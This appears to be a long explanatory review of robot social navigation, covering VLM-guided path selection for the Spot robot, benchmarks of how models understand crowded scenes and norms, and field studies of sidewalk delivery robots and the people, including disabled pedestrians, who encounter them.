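score of a path = planner's score + λ × exp(−age / τ) × similarity to the VLM's choice

Here, age is the time since the VLM saw the scene, and τ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. With τ at 4 seconds, two-second-old advice keeps 61% of its weight and eight-second-old advice keeps 14%. This version needed 1.31 takeovers per 100 metres. A variant that also limits how far the VLM can overrule the planner needed 0.87. These figures measure safety more than manners, but manners also depend on the robot carrying out a polite choice in the right place.

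The same study suggests that a robot should not always consult a VLM. On ordinary stretches of pavement, the VLM's choices were further from the human operator's path than the planner's were. Peng and colleagues propose asking the VLM only when the planner is uncertain. VLM-Social-Nav uses a cruder version of this, in which a detector calls the VLM only when it detects people, gestures or doors.

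### What 54 people chose

Before designing the full system, Fang and colleagues checked whether a VLM would choose the same paths as people. Experts drew three or four feasible paths on each of several images from SCAND. Fifty-four participants picked the path that matched how they would normally walk while respecting social norms, and the team gave the VLM each image 12 times.

People often disagreed, so there was no single correct answer. The team reports that the VLM's two most frequent choices matched the most common human choices in the majority of images. This is a fairly easy test to pass. If it means that the model's top two included the path people chose most often, two paths picked at random would include it half the time with four paths and two-thirds of the time with three.

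The result makes the approach plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well the robot the team later built would perform. The experts drew sensible paths by hand, while Spot's planner generates its own. Participants also chose paths they would walk themselves, and someone willing to squeeze past a queue might object to a robot doing so.

### Ladder, conversation, photograph and queue

The team then tested Spot in four staged scenes, each with a social zone that the robot was supposed to stay out of:

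- **Ladder:** a person on a ladder wipes a glass wall. The zone is a square with sides of 1.8 metres, in case the person falls.
- **Conversation:** two people walk along talking, with a third person walking alone. The zone is the space between the two.
- **Photograph:** one person photographs another while a third looks at a phone. The zone lies between the photographer and the subject.
- **Queue:** several people wait at a vending machine. The zone is the line they form.

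They ran their system and five others three times in each scene. G-MPC predicts how groups move, and AttnGraph-RL is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. ViNT is a navigation model pretrained on large collections of robot recordings, including SCAND. GSON uses a VLM to identify groups and then steers around them. The team set up the fifth, VLM-Social-Nav, from its published description and used their own software to detect people.

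The table shows the averages, in seconds, for the conversation scene. "Facing" means a person was within 3 metres and inside a 30-degree cone in front of the robot.

| System | Time to goal | Within 0.25 m of a person | Facing a person | In the social zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-MPC | 68.1 | 1.73 | 5.69 | 2.63 |
| AttnGraph-RL | over 90 | 0.20 | 1.66 | 0 |
| ViNT | 47.1 | 1.54 | 4.01 | 1.43 |
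| VLM-Social-Nav | over 90 | 4.99 | 7.57 | 0 |
| GSON | 38.3 | 0 | 6.59 | 1.35 |
| Fang and colleagues' system | 28.5 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |

VLM-Social-Nav never entered the space between the two people talking, but it did not reach its goal within the 90-second limit. It stopped and rotated in front of a pedestrian, blocking the way, and spent more time than any other system within a quarter of a metre of a person. In the queue scene it kept turning right until it got stuck in front of an obstacle, again without entering the zone. A test that counted only intrusions would have given it a perfect score in both scenes, although it reached the goal in neither.

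The new system reached its goal and stayed out of the zone in every scene. In the ladder scene, it took 28.5 seconds. VLM-Social-Nav did nearly as well, taking 32.2 seconds and spending 0.7 seconds inside the zone, but GSON spent 8.3 seconds close to the ladder. GSON looks for groups, so it wouldn't be expected to give extra room to one person who might fall. AttnGraph-RL collided with the ladder. In the photograph scene, GSON failed one of three trials and passed behind the person posing in the other two, which might have spoiled the picture.

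### How strong the evidence is

Each system had only 12 runs. A robot that intruded in one run out of five, on average, would have about a 7% chance of completing all 12 without intruding. The difference between 28 seconds and a timeout is too large to dismiss, but smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The paper's strongest claims also go slightly beyond its results. According to the abstract, the system spent the least time facing pedestrians, but in the conversation scene AttnGraph-RL faced them for 1.66 seconds and the new system for 1.80. That comparison favors AttnGraph-RL unfairly because it never reached its goal. The queue scene is a fairer test because GSON did reach its goal. There, GSON faced people for 2.36 seconds and the new system for 2.70, according to the results listed in Wizwand's *Social Robot Navigation on Queuing experimental scenario 1.0*.

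On their project page, Fang and colleagues say that their system spent the lowest proportion of navigation time on non-compliant behaviour on all metrics. That appears to be wrong, because according to Wizwand's figures, GSON faced people for 8% of its time in the queue scene and the new system for 10%. The difference is only a third of a second, which hardly matters to people in a queue.

A more serious limitation is that the people in the scenes did not rate the robot. The team measured interruptions instead, to avoid the subjectivity of surveys. This makes sense for a photograph, where standing in the line of sight is plainly an interruption, but it works less well for distance. The personal-space measure counts only time within 0.25 metres, while the Hertfordshire trials found an average comfortable distance of 0.57 metres. A robot could pass everybody at 0.3 metres and get a perfect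 score on this measure. The participants also stood or walked where the team had told them to, so they were less free than passers-by to step aside, hesitate or stare at a robot dog.

People who encountered VLM-Social-Nav in its own trials were satisfied with it, so these results do not show that it is worthless. The scenes here were harder, and most included several people. A reconstructed system may also perform worse than the original.

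### How much the VLM contributed

Two further tests suggest that much of the improvement came from the planning around the VLM. In one, the team drew only the first 1.2 metres of each path, so the VLM was in effect choosing a direction. It then made the same choice as VLM-Social-Nav in 33 of 37 snapshots. Seeing where a path led evidently mattered more than which model was used, since a right turn that looks polite for the next metre can still lead to a wall.

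The other test varied how far ahead the system predicted people's movement. In ten scenes with known groups, the planner generated 36 paths at a time. Before the VLM saw any of these paths, the team counted how many cut through a group.

| Prediction horizon | Paths that interrupted a group |
|---|---|
| None | 39.17% |
| 0.4 s | 29.44% |
| 0.8 s | 26.39% |
| 1.2 s | 21.11% |
| 1.6 s | 15.83% |
| 2.0 s | 12.50% |
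| 2.4 s | 8.89% |

With the full horizon, even a random choice among these paths would have avoided the groups about 91% of the time. Prediction probably helps because the expected positions of people walking together fill the gap between them on the map. This part of the system has no information about conversations or manners.

The VLM is still useful alongside the test. Someone on a ladder is not a group, and predicting that they will stay still doesn't reveal that they might fall. But the team did not run Spot with a simpler rule instead of the VLM, such as taking the shortest candidate path, so it is unknown how many of the 12 clean runs were due to the VLM's choice.

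The authors describe three ways in which their system can fail:

- **No memory:** the VLM sees only the current image, so it can miss the end of a long queue that is out of view.
- **Competing activities:** when people are doing several things at once, or their intentions are unclear, the VLM may give priority to the wrong norm.
- **Missing candidates:** the step that reduces the paths to between three and six may throw out the best one, which leaves the robot to squeeze past people or take a needlessly long detour.

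Adding memory may be difficult. When Peng and colleagues gave their VLM one or two earlier images as well as the current one, its choices became slightly worse. A map that records where the queue was might work better than more images.

### Instructions that change the controller

In these systems, the robot's social behavior comes from the prompt and the training data. *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lets the user influence it. The paper's benchmark runs only in simulation and gives a robot written instructions in a hospital or a warehouse. In the paper's own system, Social-Nav-Modulator, GPT-4o reads the instruction and changes the settings of a social force controller.

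If the instruction is to follow someone, for example, GPT-4o sets the weight on people to 2.0 and the weight on the goal to 0.5. The engineers wrote these values into the prompt, so the model mainly has to recognise which kind of task it has. It can also ask an image tool to outline a person or an area of floor and then assign it a cost:

cost at distance d = C × exp(−kd), up to a maximum distance R

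The model picks C, k and R, so it can make the robot keep well away from a patient or stay off a marked area. The table shows how often each system succeeded, meaning that it completed the task and followed the rules set for it. In VLM-Nav, a VLM picks points in the image for the robot to head for. The team had to rebuild VLM-Social-Nav because its code was not public.

| Instruction, shortened | VLM-Nav | VLM-Social-Nav | Social-Nav-Modulator |
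|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Go to the reception desk | 13% | 50% | 100% |
| Stay in public areas, away from wards and patients | 55% | 30% | 90% |
| Hurry to the forklift; you can ignore safety signs | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| Go to the forklift carefully; keep out of yellow-lined areas | 17% | 0% | 67% |

GPT-4o and its tools took 7.1 seconds on average to respond, four times as long as the rebuilt VLM-Social-Nav. The new system still followed the doctor every time, because its controller needs only about 5 milliseconds per step and tracks the doctor with the laser scanner between VLM responses. The other two systems lost sight of the doctor while waiting for the VLM. Separating the controller from the VLM mattered more than a fast response, at least in a simulated hospital.

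The two forklift tasks raise the question of what a robot should do when an instruction conflicts with a norm. In the first, the user tells the robot that it can ignore safety regulations and signs. *LISN* gives no score here for keeping out of restricted areas, so a robot that drives across the yellow lines can still succeed. This scoring in effect gives the user the right to waive the rule. But the lines may be there to protect a warehouse worker, a bystander who has not agreed to the waiver.

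The 100% success rate therefore shows that the system follows instructions, but not whether it should follow them. A more informative test would record every time the robot crossed the lines in both tasks, and whether it complied, refused or asked for confirmation. When the user asked the system to respect the lines, it succeeded only two-thirds of the time, although it never hit anything.

Engineers could limit what an instruction can change. Chen and colleagues already do this for physical obstacles: their map keeps the highest penalty that any layer assigns to a spot, so the VLM cannot make a wall look passable. Social rules have no such protection. Cai and colleagues propose a formal scheme in which a minimum distance from people is a hard constraint, separate from the adjustable weights. With that constraint, "hurry" could make the robot take a more direct route without letting it brush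 past anyone.

Some rules should still give way in an emergency, and a warehouse manager may be allowed to waive others. The robot can't tell from the word "hurry" whether there is an emergency or who is speaking, so it would need other information, such as a list of who may waive which rule.

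## Testing whether models understand scenes with people

A VLM that chooses a polite path for a robot needs to identify where people are, which way they are walking and whether they are relevant to the robot's path. One good choice doesn't prove that it can do this, because the planner may have given it only good paths. *SocialNav-SUB*, a 2025 benchmark by Michael Munje and colleagues, tests this ability directly with questions about crowded scenes.

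The scenes come from the SCAND campus recordings. The team ranked them by crowd size, by how close people came and by how much the robot moved sideways, then kept 60 of the hardest. Each scene lasts 2.5 seconds, shown as ten images in which numbered circles mark the pedestrians. An overhead map shows the same numbers. The 4,968 multiple-choice questions cover three subjects:

- **Space:** is person 3 ahead of the robot, behind it or to one side, and in its way?
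- **Movement:** does person 3 end up closer to the robot or further away?
- **Social interaction:** does person 3 affect the robot's movement, and should the robot avoid, overtake, follow, yield to or not consider them next?

More than half of the questions (2,793) are about social interaction. The team recruited 153 people online in the United States, and at least five of them answered the questions for each scene, using the same images the models were given.

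### Scoring against people who disagree

The annotators often gave different answers, so the team did not write an answer key. It used two scores instead:

probability of agreement = average over questions of (share of people who gave the model's answer)

consensus-weighted agreement = average over questions of (share who gave the model's answer / share who gave the most common answer)

Suppose five people answer two questions. All five think person 2 is in the robot's way. Three think the robot should avoid person 2, and two think it should yield. A model that answers "in the way" and "yield" matches all five people on the first question and two of them on the second. Its probability of agreement is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.70, and its weighted agreement is (1 + 0.4/0.6) / 2 = 0.83. A model that chose the most common answer both times would score 0.80 and 1.00.

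The weighted score therefore gives minority answers more credit when people are more evenly divided. If people had split four to one on the second question, the minority answer would have earned 0.25 instead of 0.67. An answer that nobody gave earns nothing under either score.

The table shows the probability of agreement, with the weighted score for all questions in the last column.

| Source of answers | All | Space | Movement | Social | All, weighted |
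|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
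| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The highest possible agreement is 0.74, because no answer can match every annotator when they disagree. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed among themselves. This does not show that it understood the scenes better, because a model that reliably gives the popular answer will score higher than most individuals, who each have some unusual opinions and make some careless mistakes.

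People disagreed more about where a pedestrian was at the end of the clip than about whether the pedestrian was in the way. On average, 61% gave the most common answer to the first question and 86% to the second. Part of the reason is that the position question has four options and the other has two. Someone diagonally in front of the robot can also be both "ahead" and "to the left". When asked what the robot should do next about a person, 70% gave the most common answer, so a benchmark that accepted only that answer would have marked the other 30% wrong.

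### Why simple rules did well

The hand-written rules use the estimated positions of the robot, its goal and the pedestrians, but no images. The program draws one line from the robot to the goal and another along a pedestrian's path. If the lines cross, it answers that the pedestrian is in the way, that they affect the robot, and that the robot should avoid them.

A VLM has to work out positions from pictures, while the program receives them as numbers. The numbers did not have to be very accurate. The team's position estimates were off by 0.67 metres on average when checked on another dataset. The rules also suit crowded scenes, where most visible people have no effect on the robot. A program that ignores anyone whose path doesn't cross the robot's will usually agree with the annotators.

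The same pattern helped o4-mini. Asked what the robot was doing in relation to each person, it answered "not considering" 84% of the time, and at least one annotator had given the same answer in all but 3% of those cases. Manners matter most when the robot is avoiding, overtaking, following or yielding to someone, but when o4-mini gave one of those answers, no annotator agreed about a third of the time. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency, answering "avoiding" 54% of the time, and nearly half of those answers matched no annotator's.

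The rules' narrow lead over o4-mini is one more reason to measure positions with other software and pass them to the VLM. It doesn't show that a robot can do without a VLM, because the benchmark's questions are mainly about positions and paths, which geometry handles well. These rules would be useless for recognising a photographer or a person on a ladder.

### What helped the models

The team asked each model the questions in order, from space to social interaction, and included the model's own relevant earlier answers with each question. Without this procedure, agreement on the social questions fell from 0.47 to 0.35 for GPT-4o, from 0.48 to 0.38 for LLaVa-Next-Video and from 0.63 to 0.58 for Gemini 2.0. Agreement on space and movement hardly changed. The overhead map helped only GPT-4o, which lost 5 to 7 points in each category without it.

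The team also replaced Gemini 2.0's earlier answers with the annotators' most common ones. Its agreement on whether a person affected the robot rose from 0.64 to 0.78, and its agreement on the other social questions rose by 3 to 9 points. Some of this gain came from the substituted answers hinting at the later ones, since someone in the robot's way will usually affect it. The team reports that smaller gains remained in a further test that addressed this problem, so at least some of the model's social mistakes came from mistakes about where people were.

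In a final experiment, models had to pick the robot's next waypoint from several marked on the image. The team counted how often the models picked the waypoint the human driver had gone to, with and without a description of the scene in the prompt. The description covered who was in the way and how the robot should treat each person.

| Model | No description | Random description | Model's own | From the annotators |
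|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36% | 31% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 37% | 35% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 32% | 37% | 42% |

The annotators' descriptions raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. The models' own descriptions raised it by 3 or 4, which could be chance. Understanding the scene better therefore seems to lead to better choices, but the annotators' descriptions also included advice such as "avoid person 3", which is already part of the decision. Even with that advice, the models picked a different waypoint from the driver more than half the time, though some of those waypoints may have been just as polite.

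### Newer models and physical norms

These models are old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have published SocialNav-SUB scores for their successors. In a June 2026 survey, Cai and colleagues still cite the original results as evidence that VLMs struggle with such scenes. Researchers have given newer models other tests of social norms in physical spaces.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is an influential test with 1,853 questions about video clips filmed from a person's own viewpoint. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe. The model must choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, getting both right in 53.7% of cases, while people did so in 92.4%. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

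People did so well partly because of how the team built the test. Two people checked every question, and the team settled any disagreements, whereas SocialNav-SUB kept them. Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed over 70% of errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. This seems to conflict with SocialNav-SUB, where errors about pedestrians' positions led to wrong social answers. The results probably differ because it's easy to see that a hiker is stuck but hard to decide what to do, while in a crowd of numbered pedestrians even the positions are hard to judge.

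When asked what somebody at the camera's position should do next, models sometimes choose the action of a person they can see, a mistake that could be serious for robots. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures that each showed several people. In a baseball scene viewed from behind home plate, the right answer was the umpire's action, but Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, as the visible batter was doing. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1% across 1,000 questions, while a person who answered 200 of them scored 94.5%. GPT-5.4 was right 94.3% of the time when the correct answer was passive, such as watching, but only 50.9% of the time when it was active.

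Jung and colleagues also altered some EgoNormia questions so that one option described something another person in the scene was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by nearly half. A robot with this weakness might follow people through a door that somebody was holding open for a friend. More first-person training data may not fix this weakness. After the team fine-tuned the small model Gemma 4 on an existing dataset of this kind, its EgoGapBench score fell from 51.7% to 18.4%.

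Recognising a norm when asked about it is also easier than following it unprompted. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary goals, such as crossing a road, in 550 simulated scenes. Each goal could be reached by following an unstated norm, such as using the pedestrian crossing, or by breaking it. The models' plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance improved when the prompt named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and improved further when it stated the rule.

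The models could therefore often follow a norm they had not applied on their own. Gemini 3 Pro improved more when given a description of the relevant objects and people than when given five general norms retrieved from a large database. Zhao and colleagues conclude that noticing what matters in a scene is a bigger obstacle than knowing the norms. This fits the SocialNav-SUB results. However, a person wrote the descriptions given to Gemini and had already picked out what was relevant.

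A model specialised for robots does not clearly do better than a general-purpose one. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested version 2 of Gemini Robotics-ER on transcripts of real conversations between people and robots, asking it to label moments as a social error, a sign of social competence or neither. It scored 0.296, against 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Picking one of the three labels at random should score about 0.33. On finer judgements, such as whether the person was engaged, Gemini Robotics-ER scored 0.38 and GPT-4o-mini 0.41. These preliminary results are about conversation, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would judge a crowded corridor.

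### Asking for the action itself

Other researchers skip questions about the scene and ask the model what the robot should do. Several studies use SNEI, a set of 325 images from SCAND and a similar collection. People annotated each image with what they saw, what would happen next, what the robot should do and why. Researchers usually train on 265 images and test on the other 60.

In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model built on a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model first learned to reproduce the human annotations, then to prefer each annotation to a version with an error added, such as "continue straight" in place of "stop". The table gives the model's action accuracy (the share of test images on which it named exactly the annotated action) and the similarity between its text and the annotation.

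| Model | Action accuracy | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (version not given) | 0.417 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.254 |
| Social-LLaVA, an earlier fine-tuned model | 0.483 | 0.641 |
| E-SocialNav, first stage only, more parts trained | 0.383 | 0.509 |
| E-SocialNav, final version | 0.550 | 0.688 |

The final version answered about 11 times as fast as GPT-4o, which is an advantage on a moving robot. The evidence that it chooses better actions is weak, because the gap between 0.550 and 0.450 is only six images out of 60, and the uncertainty around 0.550 runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.68.

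GPT-4o's score also depends on how researchers prompt it. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) had it choose from six actions, such as "stop" and "forward left". With no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question), GPT-4o scored 0.550 on SNEI, the same as the final E-SocialNav. E-SocialNav's lead over GPT-4o could therefore come from the answer format as much as from social judgement, although the two studies may have used different test images.

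They then compared ten system prompts. All began with the same task description, and nine also told the model to compete against humans, other AI systems or its past self. Some of those nine also told it to explain its reasoning or perception. GPT-4o's accuracy on SNEI ranged from 0.500 with the task description alone to 0.633 with the prompt that told it to explain its reasoning and compete against humans. The same prompt gave the highest accuracy on MUSON, a set of 800 images with 160 for testing, but accuracy there ranged only from 0.500 to 0.563.

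The best of ten prompts on 60 images will look good partly by luck, so GPT-4o's best score doesn't show that it is more polite when it competes with people. The results are more consistent for three small fine-tuned models, which all did best on both datasets when told to explain their perception and reasoning and compete against their past selves. Other prompts lowered accuracy. For example, a simple instruction to compete against humans cut one model's accuracy on SNEI from 0.450 to 0.267. It's unclear why competition would matter, and Xiao and Yamasaki offer only an analogy with human motivation.

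### Why a similar explanation can name the wrong action

In *SocialNav-MoE*, Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) trained another small model, with 5.74 billion parameters in total, on SNEI. They report that its answers resemble the annotations more closely than GPT-4o's or Claude's do. It scored 0.551 on one similarity measure, compared with 0.376 for GPT-4o and 0.417 for Claude. They do not report action accuracy, which is how often the model chose the annotated action.

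A common similarity measure, BERTScore, compares the words of two texts through numerical codes that represent their meaning in context. Precision, P, takes each word of the model's answer, finds the most similar word in the reference, and averages these similarities. Recall, R, does the same starting from the reference. The final score is

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "The robot should turn left slowly" and the model answers "The robot should turn right slowly". Five of the six words are identical. If "left" and "right" have a similarity of 0.8, because they occur in similar contexts, and the other words score 1, then P, R and F1 are all about 0.97. But the robot would turn the wrong way, perhaps into the person it was supposed to avoid. "Wait here until she has passed" would score much lower against "The robot should stop", although the robot would stop in both cases.

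The measure also gives higher scores to text written in the style of the references. In the E-SocialNav comparison, GPT-4o's precision was 0.08 and its recall 0.44, which suggests that it covered much of the reference but added a lot of other text. A model fine-tuned on the annotations learns their length and phrasing, so its score rises even if its decisions don't improve. The E-SocialNav variant with more parts trained produced text much closer to the references than GPT-4o did, but it chose the annotated action less often. In the prompt study, telling one model to compete against humans cut its accuracy to 0.267 but made its scene descriptions more similar to the references.

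The name of a measure can hide this problem. *Enhancing Lightweight Vision Language Models through Group Competitive Learning* (Zhang, Konno and colleagues, 2026) reports an "Action-F1" of 0.968 for a model with three billion parameters. This is the similarity score described above, applied to the text of the action, so it does not mean that 97% of the actions were correct. Kawabata and colleagues used similarity as the reward in training, so a model could get a high reward for the wrong direction. They found that this reward worked better than one for exact matches, but they measured this by similarity too.

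Exact matching has the opposite fault, because it rejects reasonable alternatives. In one of the SocialNav-MoE "failures", the model proposed a slight right turn where the annotation was to continue slowly, but the team considers both acceptable. In SocialNav-SUB, two annotators choosing what the robot should do next about a person agreed only about 53% of the time. If people disagree as much about the SNEI images, a typical person might also score not far above 0.5, and 0.550 would be close to human performance. The E-SocialNav and prompt studies report no human score for comparison.

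A better test would collect answers from several people for each image and give a model credit for any action that a fair share of them chose. SocialNav-SUB already does this for its questions, and EgoNormia has a separate task in which the model must pick out every sensible action. Even then, "turn left" doesn't specify how far to turn or how much room to leave, so a model could name the right action and the robot could still pass too close to someone.

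## Delivery robots on city sidewalks

On Monday 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of small wheeled robots blocking the sidewalk. They belonged to Coco, which uses them to deliver restaurant meals. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco blamed an error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station to start the day. In a statement quoted in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco said the robots were back to normal within minutes and that it had fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* reports that residents were frustrated about jams on the sidewalks.

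Coco explained how the robots got their routes, but not whether they were driving themselves or being steered by remote operators when they got in each other's way. The cluster is therefore poor evidence that any single robot misjudged a gap or broke a social norm.

### Why a rule that suits one robot can fail for many

Robots in a fleet usually run the same software, so they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten robots has a 5% chance of being on a certain block at any time. If they move independently, three or more will be there together about 1% of the time. But if a closed street sends all ten down that block, they all meet there, even though each took the detour that would be best for a single robot. On a sidewalk 2.4 metres wide, one robot 0.55 metres wide leaves plenty of room to pass, but three side by side leave 0.75 metres,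 which is too narrow for many wheelchair users.

Polite rules can also fail when robots apply them to each other. Pedestrians can easily deal with a robot that stops for whoever is in front of it and waits for them to move, but two robots following this rule could wait for each other indefinitely. Engineers can add a way to break the tie. Someone also has to stagger departures and limit how many robots use a block, because a robot's own planner may have no information about the rest of the fleet.

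Small trials are unlikely to reveal such problems. In Streetsblog SF (2022), a researcher named Larco said that early city pilots had produced no real conflicts with pedestrians, but that a much larger deployment or a denser area might. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), a study of a six-month pilot in Pittsburgh, reports that at most three robots were active at once. Chicago had about 100 robots in the spring of 2026.

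### Who makes room

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) studies robots from the delivery company Starship among people going about their ordinary business. The team followed the robots for three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, recorded about 12 hours of video and made further observations in Tallinn.

*Robots Among Us* reports observations of delivery robots in two settings. Most people barely looked at the robots, but many made room for them. Pairs of pedestrians went into single file, a window cleaner stopped work to let a robot by, and a restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited to put down a traffic cone. One pedestrian nearly tripped when the robot ahead braked suddenly with no visible obstacle in its path. The researchers did not study the company's remote operators, so they can't tell from their video whether the robot's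 software or a person caused the stop. Either way, the pedestrian had no way to predict it. The paper notes that eye contact and body language, which help pedestrians and cyclists coordinate, are useless with a robot.

The imbalance was clearer in Seoul. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks walking with delivery robots in two districts and interviewing people they met. Pedestrians consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely yielded in return. A robot honked or played a recorded request to pass when a person blocked its path, but silently went around a dog, a box or another robot. Cheon and Shin call this expectation that people will yield "robot privilege".

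These robots could evidently make detours, so an inability to steer doesn't fully explain the honking. But they were less autonomous than they looked. Employees in casual clothes followed them with phones and controllers, adjusting their routes and speed, and hid when customers arrived. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) therefore describes the conduct of robots and their operators together. The setting also mattered. In the crowded central district, people hurried past looking ahead or at their phones and often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment. In the quieter district, people stopped to watch them.

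Researchers can also measure how close two parties come to colliding by using post-encroachment time, which is the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a cyclist reaches a spot 0.8 seconds after a robot clears it, the value is 0.8 seconds. Smaller values mean they came closer to colliding. Gehrke and colleagues used this measure at Northern Arizona University in *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*. According to *Sharing the Sidewalk*, they found that many encounters carried a high risk of collision, that pedestrians and cyclists changed course to avoid the robots, and that the problem was slightly worse for cyclists. If researchers counted only collisions, they would credit the robots for avoidance by pedestrians and cyclists.

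### Stuck robots and the people who free them

The Pittsburgh pilot ran from June to December 2021 with robots from a startup, Kiwibot. At first employees walked near the robots, and later a remote operator monitored the robots. The research team watched 25 hours of operation over 16 sessions and interviewed eight passers-by. The team saw no collisions or near misses, but the chosen routes were mostly wide or quiet, and the robots did not go out in heavy rain or snow. Customers placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot simulated another 1,400.

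Robots got stuck on cracks, grates and work equipment. One was blocked by a vacuum tube running across the sidewalk from a shop to a van. It turned round, came back and tried again, until a construction worker lifted the tube. A woman picked another robot out of a gap and patted it. Late in the pilot, a robot that had fallen into a grate sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A passer-by who was on the phone pushed it out with her foot, and the screen changed to "THANK YOU".

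The helpers often seemed pleased, and a single rescue takes very little effort. But a company that relies on such rescues gets free labour from people who are not its customers. The Pittsburgh team asks whether a robot that acts distressed manipulates passers-by into helping. In Seoul, couriers and other street workers learned the robots' timetable and moved their carts out of the way in advance. Restaurant staff had to carry meals outside and load them, which human riders used to do.

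In the 17 incidents recorded during the Pittsburgh pilot, seven people kicked a robot and three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. In another incident, a robot collided with a seated café customer. Depending on how people react, a cautious robot can also make the street harder to use without touching anyone. Two boys stood in front of a robot, which stopped, and they stayed there until an employee came over. A woman stepped into the road to keep her barking dogs away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve around her.

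### People who can't easily step aside

A pedestrian who can see the robot and move quickly loses a second or two by giving way, but a robot on a curb cut (the ramp between sidewalk and road) can block a wheelchair user's only route. *Sharing the Sidewalk* mentions that this happened during an earlier pilot in Pittsburgh. In the 2021 pilot, however, a wheelchair user who met a robot on a crossing rated it five out of five for safety. She said it would stop before reaching her and wait until she had moved, which made it easy to predict. Her interview is encouraging, but the team rarely saw disabled people near the robots, so it's unclear how common her experience was.

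Blind people may not know that there is a robot to avoid. Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, interviewed 17 people with visual impairments in the spring of 2021 about vacuum robots, drones and delivery robots. Participants worried about tripping over a low robot, and about a robot breaking their cane or confusing their guide dog. Only six had experience with delivery robots, so their fears were partly about robots in general. The fears are still reasonable, because a cane user may find a quiet robot only by hitting it. If a robot sounded a horn like the one in Seoul, a blind person would know that something was there and that they were expected to move, but not which way was clear.

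A collision in West Hollywood in September 2025 shows how yielding can go wrong. A robot from Serve Robotics, another delivery company, collided with the mobility scooter of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Chaney says the robot blocked him wherever he moved and then crossed the sidewalk to cut him off. According to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), Serve said the robot had tried to yield and then stopped completely.

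Both accounts could be true if Chaney and the robot fell into a reciprocal dance, in which the robot's attempts to yield looked like attempts to block. A robot that stops early is easier to understand, as the woman in Pittsburgh found, but it may leave no way past on a narrow sidewalk. Inside Edition describes Serve's robots as "primarily autonomous", but a remote operator could still have been involved in this encounter, so it is too early to blame either the planner or a person.

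Serve Robotics expressed regret, promised to improve its robots' navigation and said it was speeding up the launch of a council of disability advocates, according to the entertainment site Soap Central. The company also says that its robots recognise wheelchairs and other mobility aids, and that they yield or leave the sidewalk so that nobody has to move for them. The robots carry a customer service number in raised lettering and braille, but a blind person who wanted to complain would first have to find the robot and touch it. Chaney received death threats online after speaking out, which may discourage other people from reporting such encounters.

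### Two broken bus shelters

In March 2026, two delivery robots, one from Serve and one from Coco, drove into glass bus shelters in Chicago within three days of each other. The companies gave different causes in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Serve said that all three of its robot's sensors had failed to detect the glass. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard for its robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had then chosen to go through the shelter to get around a post.

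Serve relies on several sensors so that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of three sensors misses an obstacle once in 100 passes. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it once in a million passes. But if all three have trouble detecting clean glass, they will tend to fail together, and the rate for glass walls could be close to one in 100. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor that could help because sound, unlike light, does not pass through glass.

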